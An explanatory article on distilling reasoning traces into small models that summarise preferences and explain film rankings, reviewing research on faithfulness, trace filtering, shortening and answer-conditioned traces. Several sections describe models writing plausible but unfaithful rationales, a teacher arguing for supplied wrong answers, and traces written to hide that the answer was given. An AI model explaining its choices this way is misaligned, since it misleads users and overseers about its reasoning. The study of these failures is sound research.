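# Distilling reasoning traces into small models that summarise preferences and explain choices

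## What is distilled, and what a rationale can be true to

Reasoning-trace distillation trains a small language model on text that a larger one wrote while working through a problem. In this case, the larger model reads what a person has liked and disliked, works out in writing what the pattern might be, ranks some new options and gives reasons for the ranking. Developers then train the small model to write the same kind of text, so that it can do the job at a fraction of the price, possibly on a phone.

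A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has more of these than a small one. Some models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final output. The trace can influence the answer because each token becomes part of the input for the next, but it does not show the arithmetic the model used to pick each token.

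In distillation, a student model is trained on text written by a teacher model. *Running golf swing analysis on an Android device* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes an everyday case. Gemini, Google's large model, wrote a critique of each swing in a folder of golf videos. The developers then trained Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, to imitate those critiques.

The idea is older than reasoning models. In 2006 Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) recounts. Hinton and colleagues worked this up into knowledge distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learned from the teacher's whole spread of probabilities, which they softened like this:

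q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the teacher's raw score for option i, and T is the temperature. Raising T makes the teacher's probabilities more even, so the student also learns which wrong answers scored nearly as high as the right one. A student trained on written traces usually gets less information at each step, because it sees only the token the teacher wrote. But it gets hundreds of tokens of worked steps instead of the single label used in the earlier method.

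### Why train a small model at all

The plainest reason to use a small model is money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, one of the strongest public models at the end of 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a film service sends 1,500 tokens of viewing history and candidate films with each request and gets 1,000 tokens back, a million requests cost $52,000. *Less Is More* (2026) quotes prices of $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at which the same million requests cost $550. A model running on the user's own phone has no fee per request, though it uses a little battery.

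Response time depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. Small models, which *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) puts at hundreds of millions to a few billion parameters, write quickly. On mobile hardware, *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026) measured about 80 tokens per second for a model of 0.6 billion parameters and about 34 for one of 2 billion. At those rates, a trace of 500 tokens delays the answer by about six seconds on the first model and fifteen on the second. *PrivScope* (2026), a tool that strips private details from requests, was tested on a laptop with five models, and the slowest had only 3.8 billion parameters. It took 9.65 seconds, while a model of 7 billion took 3.81, because the smaller model's wordier output made more work for the later stages.

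Privacy is another reason to use a small model. What a person watches, reads and buys can reveal a lot about them, and a model that runs on their device can use that history without sending it anywhere. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) points out that logging, telemetry and poor disk security can still expose the data. People already carry hardware that can run such models. In June 2026, Apple announced an on-device model with 3 billion parameters and another with 20 billion that activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

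Without further training, a small model may run well on a phone but do the job poorly. Gemma's golf advice was "fairly generic" until O'Reilly and colleagues trained it on Gemini's critiques. People use distillation in the hope that a small model can come close to a large one if the task is narrow enough.

### Mara's films

Mara, an invented film-goer, gave five stars to *Arrival*, *Moon* and *Her*, and two stars to *Transformers* and *Armageddon*. Later she watched *Ex Machina* and liked it. To test a model, an experimenter leaves *Ex Machina* out of her history, mixes it with 19 other films and asks the model to rank all 20, with nothing in the input to show which film was left out.

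Everything a teacher writes in this example is invented too. Its reasoning trace might run:

> Arrival, Moon and Her got five stars. All three are science fiction, but so are Transformers and Armageddon, so genre alone does not explain the ratings. The favourites are slow and stay close to one person, while the other two are loud and built around action scenes. Among the candidates, Gattaca and Contact fit well. Ex Machina fits too, but it is colder than Her and turns violent, so it ranks third. Interstellar is bigger and noisier, so it ranks fourth, and Battleship ranks last.

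After the trace come the outputs that somebody might actually use. One is a preference summary, a short description in words of what the person likes and dislikes:

> Likes quiet, thoughtful science fiction that stays close to one character. Dislikes loud action films built on spectacle.

Next comes the ranking, with *Gattaca* first, *Contact* second, *Ex Machina* third, *Interstellar* fourth and so on down to *Battleship* in twentieth place. Each film carries a rationale, which is text offered as the reason for that particular choice. For *Ex Machina* it reads:

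> This is a quiet, enclosed story about a man and a machine that may have a mind. It is close to *Her* in subject and to *Moon* in scale.

The summary is about Mara, and a system can store it and reuse it later. The rationale is about one decision. The trace is working text that a product may never show to anyone. *STARec* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a recommender discussed in its own section below, names summarising preferences and generating rationales as the foundational abilities a student should learn from its teacher.

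In the format that Wu and colleagues use, the model writes the trace first, then each film's title followed by a brief rationale. Because a language model writes from left to right, it has already placed *Ex Machina* third when it starts explaining that choice. The trace could have influenced the placement, but the film's rationale could not. The rationale can therefore only report a decision already made, and it may do so rightly or wrongly.

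### Scoring the ranking

The usual score for a ranking like this is NDCG@K, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first K places. In general it adds up credit for every relevant item, with less credit further down the list, and divides by the best total possible. Mara's test has one relevant film, so the formula shrinks to the one in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024). If the film stands at rank r, then

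NDCG@K = 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r ≤ K, and 0 otherwise.

Rank 1 scores 1/log₂2 = 1, rank 2 scores 0.63, and rank 3 scores 1/log₂4 = 0.5, so the teacher's ranking above scores 0.5. Rank 20 scores 0.23 if K is 20 and 0 if K is 10. Experimenters average the score over many users, and many report it multiplied by 100.

Shuffling the 20 films at random would give an average NDCG@20 of 0.35, so a score of 0.6 is less far above chance than it looks. On NDCG@1, the average would be only 0.05. A film's rank among 20 also differs from its rank in the whole catalogue. If two of 19 randomly drawn films rank above *Ex Machina*, then roughly 300 films in a catalogue of 3,000 would probably rank above it.

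The formula also has no term for the rationale, so the score would stay at 0.5 if the sentence about *Ex Machina* were removed or replaced with a false one.

### Plausible and faithful

A rationale therefore needs its own standards, and researchers have settled on two, plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They criticise many papers for blurring the two. To show the difference, they use the example of a component that learns to produce explanations by training on explanation texts. They write that such training promotes plausibility but gives "no faithfulness guarantee". A student trained on a teacher's rationales learns in the same way, so its rationales have no such guarantee either.

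People who judge a rationale can't see the computation behind it, so Jacovi and Goldberg hold that their judgments measure only its plausibility. A rationale can also help people without being faithful to that computation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

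In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful account must correctly describe the causes in the model's computation, but may leave out whatever made no important difference. They break this down into four conditions. First, the stated steps must be causally relevant. If changing "slow" to "fast" in Mara's trace left the ranking the same, that step did not affect the ranking. Second, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasons and not on something else. Third, the account must be complete, meaning that it omits no important cause. Fourth, the reasoning should be sound, though they hold this condition more loosely because a model can reason badly, and a faithful trace would then show the bad reasoning.

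No real explanation is likely to pass all of these tests in every case. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any readable account is an approximation and loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. For example, a student model might rank well-known films by their mood and obscure ones by little more than their genre label. Its rationales would then be fairly faithful for the well-known films and much less so for the obscure ones.

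Faithfulness is hard to assess in practice because it depends on whether a trace matches the model's internal reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this problem formally in *FaithCoT-Bench*. To work around it, they had two experts label traces by visible signs, such as skipped steps. This is a reasonable approach, but it relies on human judgment of the text, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against.

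### Three things a rationale can be true to

Faithfulness as defined so far involves one model and its own explanation. Distillation adds a second model, and recommending something also involves a person. So when a student writes that *Ex Machina* is quiet, enclosed and close to *Her*, the sentence might be true to the teacher's computation, the student's own computation, or Mara's actual reasons for her preferences.

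Suppose the student puts *Ex Machina* first, scoring 1 where its teacher scored 0.5, and writes nearly the same rationale word for word. Mara's favourites came out in 2009, 2013 and 2016, and the films she marked down came out in 1998 and 2007, so her ratings split by year as cleanly as by mood. If the input lists release years, the student may simply be moving up everything from 2009 or later, and writing about quietness because its training text was full of such sentences. The rationale would then be false of the student, and the perfect score would not reveal this. The problem would show up with other films, because the student would move *Battleship* (2012) up the list and *Gattaca* (1997) down.

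The same sentence may still be true to the teacher. If mood did move *Ex Machina* up in the larger network's ranking, the student has correctly described a computation that took place in a different model. A match with the teacher's trace is not enough to establish this, because the trace is also only text. The teacher may have ranked *Ex Machina* near the top because many web pages recommend it to people who loved *Her*, and then written an argument about mood. A student trained on that argument could still learn to rank by mood. Its rationale would then be faithful to its own decision, even though the argument it learned from was not faithful to the teacher's decision.

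The golf app shows a simpler reason the two models can diverge. Gemini, the teacher, processed the whole video, while the small student model gets only four still frames, a limitation O'Reilly openly admits. The teacher can base a remark about a swing's tempo on movement, but the student has to base it on something else.

A rationale can also be true or false of Mara herself. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu that being faithful to a model's decision process differs from giving the right argument for the task. Mara's three favourites all run under two hours and ten minutes, and the two films she marked down run past two hours and twenty. Perhaps she watches late in the evening and loses interest in long films. If so, the rationale about quietness is wrong about her even if both models ranked by mood, and *Contact* and *Interstellar*, both long,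 will disappoint her. Neither model could have done better, because the input didn't include running times. It is also possible that she does love quiet films but the student sorts by year, in which case the rationale describes Mara correctly but misdescribes how the student ranked the films.

How much each failure matters depends on the reader. Someone choosing a film mostly needs the rationale to be right about the film and her own taste. A developer who wants to predict the student model's future recommendations needs it to be right about the student. Used without qualification, "faithful" means true to the computation of the model that made the decision, which is the student when the student is in use.

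Asking a person why she chose something may not reveal her actual reasons. Barez and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. Mara might say that she likes quiet films, without ever having noticed how long the other films were.

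## How teacher traces are produced, filtered and shortened

The teacher produces more text than the student needs, so developers rarely train the student on all of it. They discard much of it, mostly with automatic rules. This matters for rationales because most of these rules don't check whether the reasoning produced the answer.

Later recipes often resemble one that DeepSeek published in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of 804,745 training examples, about 600,000 of them worked solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek used the set to train six smaller models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. The examples average about 5,400 tokens each, or some 4.3 billion in total. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating the data at $10,000 in rented computing, a little over a cent per example. The teacher for the reasoning problems was a version of DeepSeek-R1 saved partway through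 training.

### From prompt to kept trace

The developer first chooses the prompts. DeepSeek strongly favoured problems with checkable answers, and mathematics and code make up three quarters of its set. For a film recommender, a prompt could take the same form as Mara's test, with the missing film as the correct answer.

Test questions have to stay out of the training set, or the student's later scores will be a poor measure of its ability. DeepSeek's researchers took their mathematics prompts only from competitions held before 2023, and they removed text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question. They concede that this matching misses paraphrases.

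Next, the teacher writes several traces for each prompt. It picks tokens partly at random, so one trace might be based on mood, another on directors and another on release years. DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt and kept all the correct ones. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) stopped sampling for each prompt at the first correct answer.

Extra attempts rescue hard prompts, but they also let in luck. If one attempt passes with probability p, then at least one of n attempts passes with probability

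1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the developer keeps a trace whenever the missing film lands in the top three of 20, a teacher that ranked the films at random would pass 15% of the time with one attempt and 73% of the time with eight. The trace that passed would still contain a fluent argument for its ranking. A teacher can also pass multiple-choice questions by guessing, and about 97% of the traces that Griot and colleagues kept from one of their teachers were for such questions.

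A format check then removes output that a program can't use. In Mara's case, it would confirm that all 20 titles appear exactly once and that no invented films have been added. A trace that called *Armageddon* a slow and quiet film would still pass. DeepSeek's researchers also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the raw output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read".

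Filtering traces for readability is sensible, but it selects for text that people like to read, which is closer to selecting for plausibility than for faithfulness. The readable version may also not be the one that works best for the model. When DeepSeek's researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for sticking to one language in its traces, its mathematics scores held up but its coding scores fell slightly.

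For some of the everyday material, such as writing tasks, they also told a model to write its thinking in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, beginning with the user's situation, including unstated needs. Human annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy. The researchers call the results "artificial reasoning traces". These traces come closer than the rest of the set to reasoning about what a person wants, but their form follows the researchers' instructions.

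The main filter checks the outcome. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the correct one. For code, it can run the solution against tests. Where answers vary too much in form, DeepSeek's researchers gave another model the reference answer and the teacher's response and asked whether the response was correct. They also told this model to consider the main reasoning steps, so it might catch an obvious blunder, but like a human reader it can judge only from the text.

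A plain outcome filter checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Suppose two traces both rank *Ex Machina* first. The reason given in one is that Mara likes quiet films about a single character, and in the other that she likes films with short titles. The filter keeps both. It would also keep a trace that explains the choice by mood, even if mood played no part in the teacher's ranking.

With tastes, the same filter also discards good reasoning. Unlike a wrong sum, a film that Mara hasn't watched yet may still be a good answer. The teacher's trace in the earlier example put *Gattaca* first and *Ex Machina* third. A developer who kept only traces that ranked the missing film first would discard that reasonable argument and might keep the one about short titles. A preference summary has no answer key, so the filter can judge it only indirectly, by the ranking that comes with it. STARec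 also uses an outcome filter, which is described in its section below.

Last, the developer removes near-duplicates, since eight attempts often produce the same argument several times. A common method is to split each text into overlapping three-word sequences, then divide the number of sequences two texts share by the number of distinct sequences across both. "Mara likes quiet science fiction films" and "Mara likes slow science fiction films" each contain four sequences and share one, so their overlap is only 1/7, though they say nearly the same thing. Two long traces can also score as almost identical when a single "not" reverses the conclusion.

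### Choosing fewer rationales

After these steps, a developer may still have several acceptable traces per prompt, and using them all isn't necessarily best. *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MoRSD, a method that tries to select the traces a particular student can learn from. It first adjusts the share of traces with correct answers to a chosen level. Then it compares three-word sequences, or a similar unit, and repeatedly drops one of the two most similar traces until six remain for each question. It keeps the three of these with the lowest "rationale difficulty".

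That score depends on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and it rises as the model gives the tokens lower probabilities. For a question q, a rationale r and the correct answer a,

RD = PPL(a | r, q) / PPL(a | q)

RD is the student's perplexity on the correct answer after reading the rationale, divided by its perplexity without the rationale. Suppose the correct answer is *Ex Machina*, and the student gives it a probability of 1 in 20 from the question alone and 1 in 4 after reading the rationale. If the title were a single token, the perplexities would be 20 and 4, and RD would be 4/20, or 0.2. A low RD means that the rationale made the correct answer easier to predict.

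A rationale can make the answer easy to predict without being a good argument. If a trace ends with "so *Ex Machina* comes first", the title becomes easy to predict whatever came before it. Yan and colleagues give an example in which a barn held 28 bales of hay, Tim added some, and it now holds 54, so he added 26. The lowest score, 3.55, belongs to a rationale stating that the barn now holds 26 bales, which contradicts the question but contains the right number. A rationale that correctly concludes that Tim stored 26 bales scores 12.66. The rationales are abbreviated in the example, so it is limited evidence, but the researchers also warn that the score may not track logical soundness.

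MoRSD raises test scores, but unevenly. Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6% over the baseline. The teacher was a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, now very old, and the students were Flan-T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. For the smallest student, much of the improvement over ordinary distillation came from one task, tracking shuffled objects, where accuracy rose from 62.2% to 83.6%. The other seven tasks gained about two points on average, and one of them got worse. All the tasks have definite answers, and none involves personal preferences.

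Removing individual selection steps also had mixed effects. On a set of arithmetic word problems, the smallest student scored 11.3% with all three steps, 5.7% without the accuracy step, 4.7% without the diversity step and 7.3% without the difficulty step. On the shuffled objects task, removing the accuracy step raised the same student's score by about seven points.

Yan and colleagues kept some rationales that had led the teacher to a wrong answer, as long as they scored well on RD, and paired them with the correct answer for training. Compared with using only correct rationales, this raised a 250-million-parameter student's accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points on four tasks, a small gain that could partly be noise. Replacing the correct answers with the teacher's own predictions lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points. Correct answers evidently mattered more to the student's accuracy than correct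 rationales, so a good test score is weak evidence that the rationales it learned from were sound.

### Shortening the traces

Reasoning models tend to write long traces, and student models trained on those traces learn to do the same. One remedy is to shorten the traces before training. Griot and colleagues tested this with 48 training runs in a study published in June 2026.

Two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each produced a little over 280,000 traces with correct answers. The Qwen model's traces were much longer, averaging from 1,750 characters on easy arithmetic to 18,734 on graduate-level science. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then rewrote each trace under instructions to keep the essential steps, the main insights and the final answer. The rewritten traces were 8.6% to 21% of the original length, depending on the teacher and the rewriting model.

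Four students, with 0.8, 8, 9 and 20 billion parameters, learned from the full traces or from one of the shortened sets. All except the largest also learned from bare answers with no trace. Most were trained in two ways: once with every parameter free to change, and once with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of added ones. These are the overall accuracies, in per cent, for students of the Qwen teacher with every parameter free to change:

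| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama | Shortened by Ministral | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| 8 billion | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 18.1 |
| 9 billion | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 55.0 |
| 20 billion | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 | not run |

Full traces gave the highest overall accuracy for every student, with both teachers and both training methods. Shortening the traces lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 8.5 percentage points. The smallest drop was for the 0.8-billion-parameter student trained with LoRA on the Qwen teacher's traces. The same student lost about six points with the other teacher, so its small loss with Qwen is weak evidence that very small models have little use for long reasoning.

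The answers-only figures probably understate how well those students can perform, because some never learned to end their output and hit the 8,192-token limit on nearly every question. With LoRA, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 78.1% when trained on answers alone and 86.2% when trained on full traces.

Shortening the traces cut the number of training tokens to 12% to 30% of the original and made training 2 to 7.6 times faster. The students also wrote reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter when answering new questions. This last saving matters most for a recommender that runs millions of times, because the developer trains the student once but pays for its output on every request. Losing three to five points of accuracy in return could be worthwhile, at least if the errors are harmless, such as a dull film suggestion.

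The content of a short trace matters, especially for weaker students. To test whether length alone was enough, Griot and colleagues cut the Qwen teacher's original traces to the length of Ministral's versions, kept the final answers, and trained seven more students on these truncated traces. The 8-billion-parameter student did worse on them than on the rewritten traces with both training methods, and so did the 0.8-billion-parameter student with LoRA. The two larger students did about as well on the truncated traces as on Ministral's versions, but no better than on Llama's. They also wrote more after training on the truncated traces. The 9-billion-parameter student typically used 316 tokens of reasoning, compared with 148 after training on Ministral's versions.

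The stumps were easy for students to predict, and training error was lower on them than on Ministral's rewrites in every case. But they were the worse training data for several of the students, so a developer who relied on training error alone would have chosen the wrong data for those students.

The effect of shortening also varied by subject. For the three larger students of the Qwen teacher, scores fell most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points, and by only 1.4 to 4 points in science. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces are dense with facts such as drug names and doses, so there is less to cut safely. In mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter student did better with shortened traces, because after training on full ones it often reached its length limit before giving an answer. The study did not test recommendations. A trace about Mara's films consists largely of titles, ratings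 and small facts about each film, so it seems closer to the medical traces, but this is a guess.

The teacher's original trace could have influenced its answer, but a different model writes the shortened version after seeing that answer. The next section discusses teachers that also see the answer first. If the rewriting model cuts a false start, or a passing remark that tipped the ranking, the trace reads better but describes the teacher's decision less well. Griot and colleagues measured accuracy and length, neither of which would reveal this problem.

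### When the teacher's trace is hidden

All of these steps require access to the teacher's trace. Developers can read the traces of open models such as DeepSeek-R1. But the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini typically show only the final answer or a brief summary of the reasoning, as Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*.

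*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives the safety argument for hiding traces. Someone who copies a strong model's abilities without permission may not copy its safety measures, and traces are especially useful for copying. The companies also have an obvious commercial reason to hide them. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that students trained on exact reasoning traces for coding and defensive security work outperformed students trained on high-level summaries, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

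A developer with permission to train on a closed model's output can still ask the model to explain its ranking in the visible answer. But this explanation comes after the hidden reasoning and may leave out most of that reasoning.

Also in November 2026, Shen, Fu and colleagues tried filling the gap with invented traces. They trained a model to write reasoning that could plausibly have led from a question to its visible answer. To test the invented traces, they used open teachers whose real traces were available for comparison, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on either the real traces or the invented ones.

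The student scored higher after training on reconstructed traces than on the teacher's own traces in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered four teachers and three tests of mathematics and science. With answers from a DeepSeek model, for example, it solved 57.9% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems after training on reconstructions and 49.3% after training on the real traces. Training on the real traces gave better safety results, with a higher share of safe replies to harmful requests for three teachers and an equal share for the fourth. Each figure comes from a single run with one small student, so the exact margins are uncertain.

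Shen and colleagues warn that their reconstructed traces "should not be interpreted as verbatim records" of a model's internal reasoning. They did find some resemblance to the real traces. When another AI model compared reconstructions with a teacher's real trace, it preferred the one based on that teacher's own answer 57% to 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This suggests that the visible answer reflects some of the teacher's style or approach, but little else.

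Another model wrote the reconstruction after the teacher had chosen the film, so it can't have influenced the choice. It might still be good training data for a film recommender. It could explain why *Ex Machina* suits Mara, and a student trained on it might rank films better.

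## Traces written with the answer already in view

Sometimes the teacher keeps getting a prompt wrong. If it has a 1% chance of ranking the missing film first, eight attempts will produce a usable trace only about 8% of the time, and the developer pays for all eight. A common fix is to show the teacher the correct answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it. The result is an answer-conditioned trace, while a trace written from the question alone is answer-blind. Both kinds pass a correctness filter if they end in the right answer, but they can produce very different students.

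### STaR and the hint

The best-known early version of the fix is *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). It is a different system from the recommender STARec, which corrects failed rankings in its own way. Instead of using a separate teacher, the researchers had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write traces for a set of questions, guided by a few worked examples. They kept the traces that reached correct answers, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

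This loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from the questions it gets wrong. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model for a new trace, a step they call rationalisation. They then removed the hint from the training example, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

If x is the question, y the answer and r the trace, ordinary sampling draws traces from p(r | x), and rationalisation draws them from p(r | x, y). The trained model will be given only x.

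The hint helped GPT-J. On a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, it scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with its own traces and 72.5% with rationalisation added. On grade-school mathematics the gain was small, from 10.1% to 10.7%. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more randomly instead of using the hint, but this produced worse models because more traces reached correct answers through bad reasoning.

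Some of the model's correct answers came with very poor arguments. One question was where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. In its trace, the model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then answered "train station", the official answer. This happened in experiments where some training examples included hints, and the model had apparently learned that the hinted option was always right.

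*Beyond the Answer* (2026) still uses this fix, giving a teacher the correct answer when a student's draft has gone wrong. It tells the teacher to treat the answer as "a checking hint, not evidence" and never to mention that anyone supplied it. These instructions are a sensible precaution against invented facts, but they also mean that a reader can't tell from the finished trace that the teacher had the answer.

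### The same 935 problems, with and without the answer

For years, few people asked whether correct traces written with the answer in view were good training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested this in July 2026 in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, changing only one variable.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, as both teacher and student. The teacher wrote traces for mathematics problems under two prompts, one containing only the problem and the other also containing the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrived at it. The researchers discarded every trace with a wrong final answer and kept the 935 problems that had a correct trace under both prompts. They then trained one student on each set of traces, with the same settings.

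These are the students' accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with the gaps calculated before rounding:

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva, graduate-level science | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025, olympiad problems | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

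The AIME figures come from only 60 problems, but the gap was at least 26 points in every run. There was no gap on the easiest level of MATH-500.

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training. Training on the answer-blind traces produced no measurable improvement, and training on the answer-conditioned ones made an already good model worse. A weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, improved with both sets, from 79.6% to 89.7% with answer-blind traces and to 82.4% with answer-conditioned ones. GPT-J may likewise have benefited from hints in 2022 because it had little reasoning ability to lose. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the student's score may still go up.

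The answer-conditioned traces were shorter, typically 18,200 characters against 24,700, so Lee and colleagues checked whether length was the cause. They cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its counterpart and trained another student on the shortened traces. That student scored 95.0%, so length was not the cause.

The damaged student ran out of tokens before answering 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. On problems that both students finished, it still scored 9.5 points lower. It had trained on shorter traces but wrote longer ones, about 17,900 characters on average against 13,900. Lee and colleagues think it had learned to write reasoning that leads to a known answer and had no practice at finding an unknown one.

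### How early the answer appears

To measure this habit, Lee and colleagues recorded where each trace first mentioned the correct answer. If pos(c) is that position in trace c, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the answer-first rate of a set of traces C is

AFR(C) = (1/|C|) Σ_{c ∈ C} 1[pos(c) < 0.2]

1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the AFR is the share of traces that mention the answer in their first fifth. It was 26.6% for the answer-blind traces and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. The answer-blind rate is well above zero, presumably because some problems are quick to solve and a short answer such as "4" can appear early by chance.

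The students learned this pattern from the traces. On the MATH-500 problems, with no answer in the prompt, the answer-conditioned student's own final answer appeared early in 48.7% of its traces, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student.

Having the answer in view lowered the student's accuracy by about a point, and most of the loss came from instructing the teacher to argue towards it. When Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt but told the teacher to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two more neutral requests, labelled "final-check" and "out-of-band", brought it to 93.7% and 94.3%.

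The researchers then split the answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. In one run, the first student scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. The two groups might have contained different kinds of problems, so the researchers also trained students on the answer-blind traces for the same problems. Those students scored 94.0% and 94.8%, which means the problems themselves did not cause the gap.

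Then they deleted the line where the answer first appeared from each of the 438 early-answer traces, typically 1.4% of the text. A student trained on what remained scored 88.8%, up from 64.2% before the deletion, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost. The 64.2% was the lowest of three runs, so the recovery may be a little overstated.

### Other models, and smaller students

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight models, each trained on its own traces. The more a model's AFR rose when it was given the answer, the more accuracy its student lost, with a correlation of 0.96. Before training, they predicted that Llama-Nemotron-8B would lose 17.4 points, and it lost 17.6. For Qwen3-1.7B, they predicted 24.4 and observed 29.8. One DeepSeek model's AFR hardly changed, and its student lost only 1.2 points.

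Eight models is a small sample, and six of them had only one training run per condition. The researchers also excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students fell below 5%. Even so, checking the AFR takes only a small batch of traces from a candidate teacher, so a developer can do it before paying for any training.

The evidence is shakier for the case that matters most here, a large teacher and a small student. Across three runs, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 85.7% when trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's answer-blind traces and 78.9% when trained on its answer-conditioned ones, but the gaps in the individual runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points. Both averages were below the 92.6% it scored before this training. The results were clearer when teachers from two other model families generated the traces for Qwen3-8B, which lost 14.8 points with one teacher and 10.2 with the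 other.

Developers who show the teacher the answer usually do so only for problems it has failed, so most of their training sets mix these rescued traces with ones written without the answer. When Lee and colleagues added enough rescued traces to make up 46% of the training set, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.2%. With the weaker DeepSeek model and a share of 28%, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. These drops are modest, but leaving out the failed problems would have given higher accuracy.

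### Does the damage reach multiple-choice questions?

Lee and colleagues found a similar loss in programming, where the share of tasks solved on one test fell from 68.3% to 58.8%. They found no loss on multiple-choice tests. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the answer-blind and answer-conditioned students scored 54.8% and 54.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they scored 37.6% and 40.2%, a difference within the noise. The researchers attribute these results to the multiple-choice format, because selecting an option takes little derivation.

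That is plausible, but both students had trained on mathematics problems, so the result shows only that the damage didn't spread from mathematics to multiple-choice questions. Answer-conditioned traces written for multiple-choice questions could still be harmful.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result on the same test in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They trained Qwen3-8B on answer-conditioned traces for 100,000 general chat requests, and its score fell from 58.1% to 49.5% on GPQA-Diamond and from 70.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025. They had no student trained on answer-blind traces to compare on these tests, so part of the fall may come from the chat material, which contained little resembling competition mathematics.

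A teacher model can reason backwards from a supplied answer on multiple-choice questions. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) gave a teacher wrong answers labelled as correct, and the teacher reproduced them 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. In one trace, it argued for option A and ruled out the other three, though the correct answer was C. In normal use the supplied answer is right, so the same behaviour would pass every correctness check.

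Telling the teacher to keep the answer to itself doesn't reliably help. Peng and colleagues measured how strongly a visible answer steers the writing of a trace:

A_traj = (1/|R|) Σ_t [H(p(· | Q, R_<t)) − H(p(· | Q, A, R_<t))]

Here Q is the question, A is the answer and R_<t is the trace up to token t. H is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. The score is high when having the answer makes each token much easier to predict. When Peng and colleagues told the teacher not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the trace, but the rescaled score rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear.

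This is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that a similar instruction restored most of the lost accuracy. One difference is that Lee and colleagues asked the teacher to derive the solution, while Peng and colleagues, in their basic version, asked it to reason step by step and hide the answer. A low AFR does not prove that the answer had no influence on a trace.

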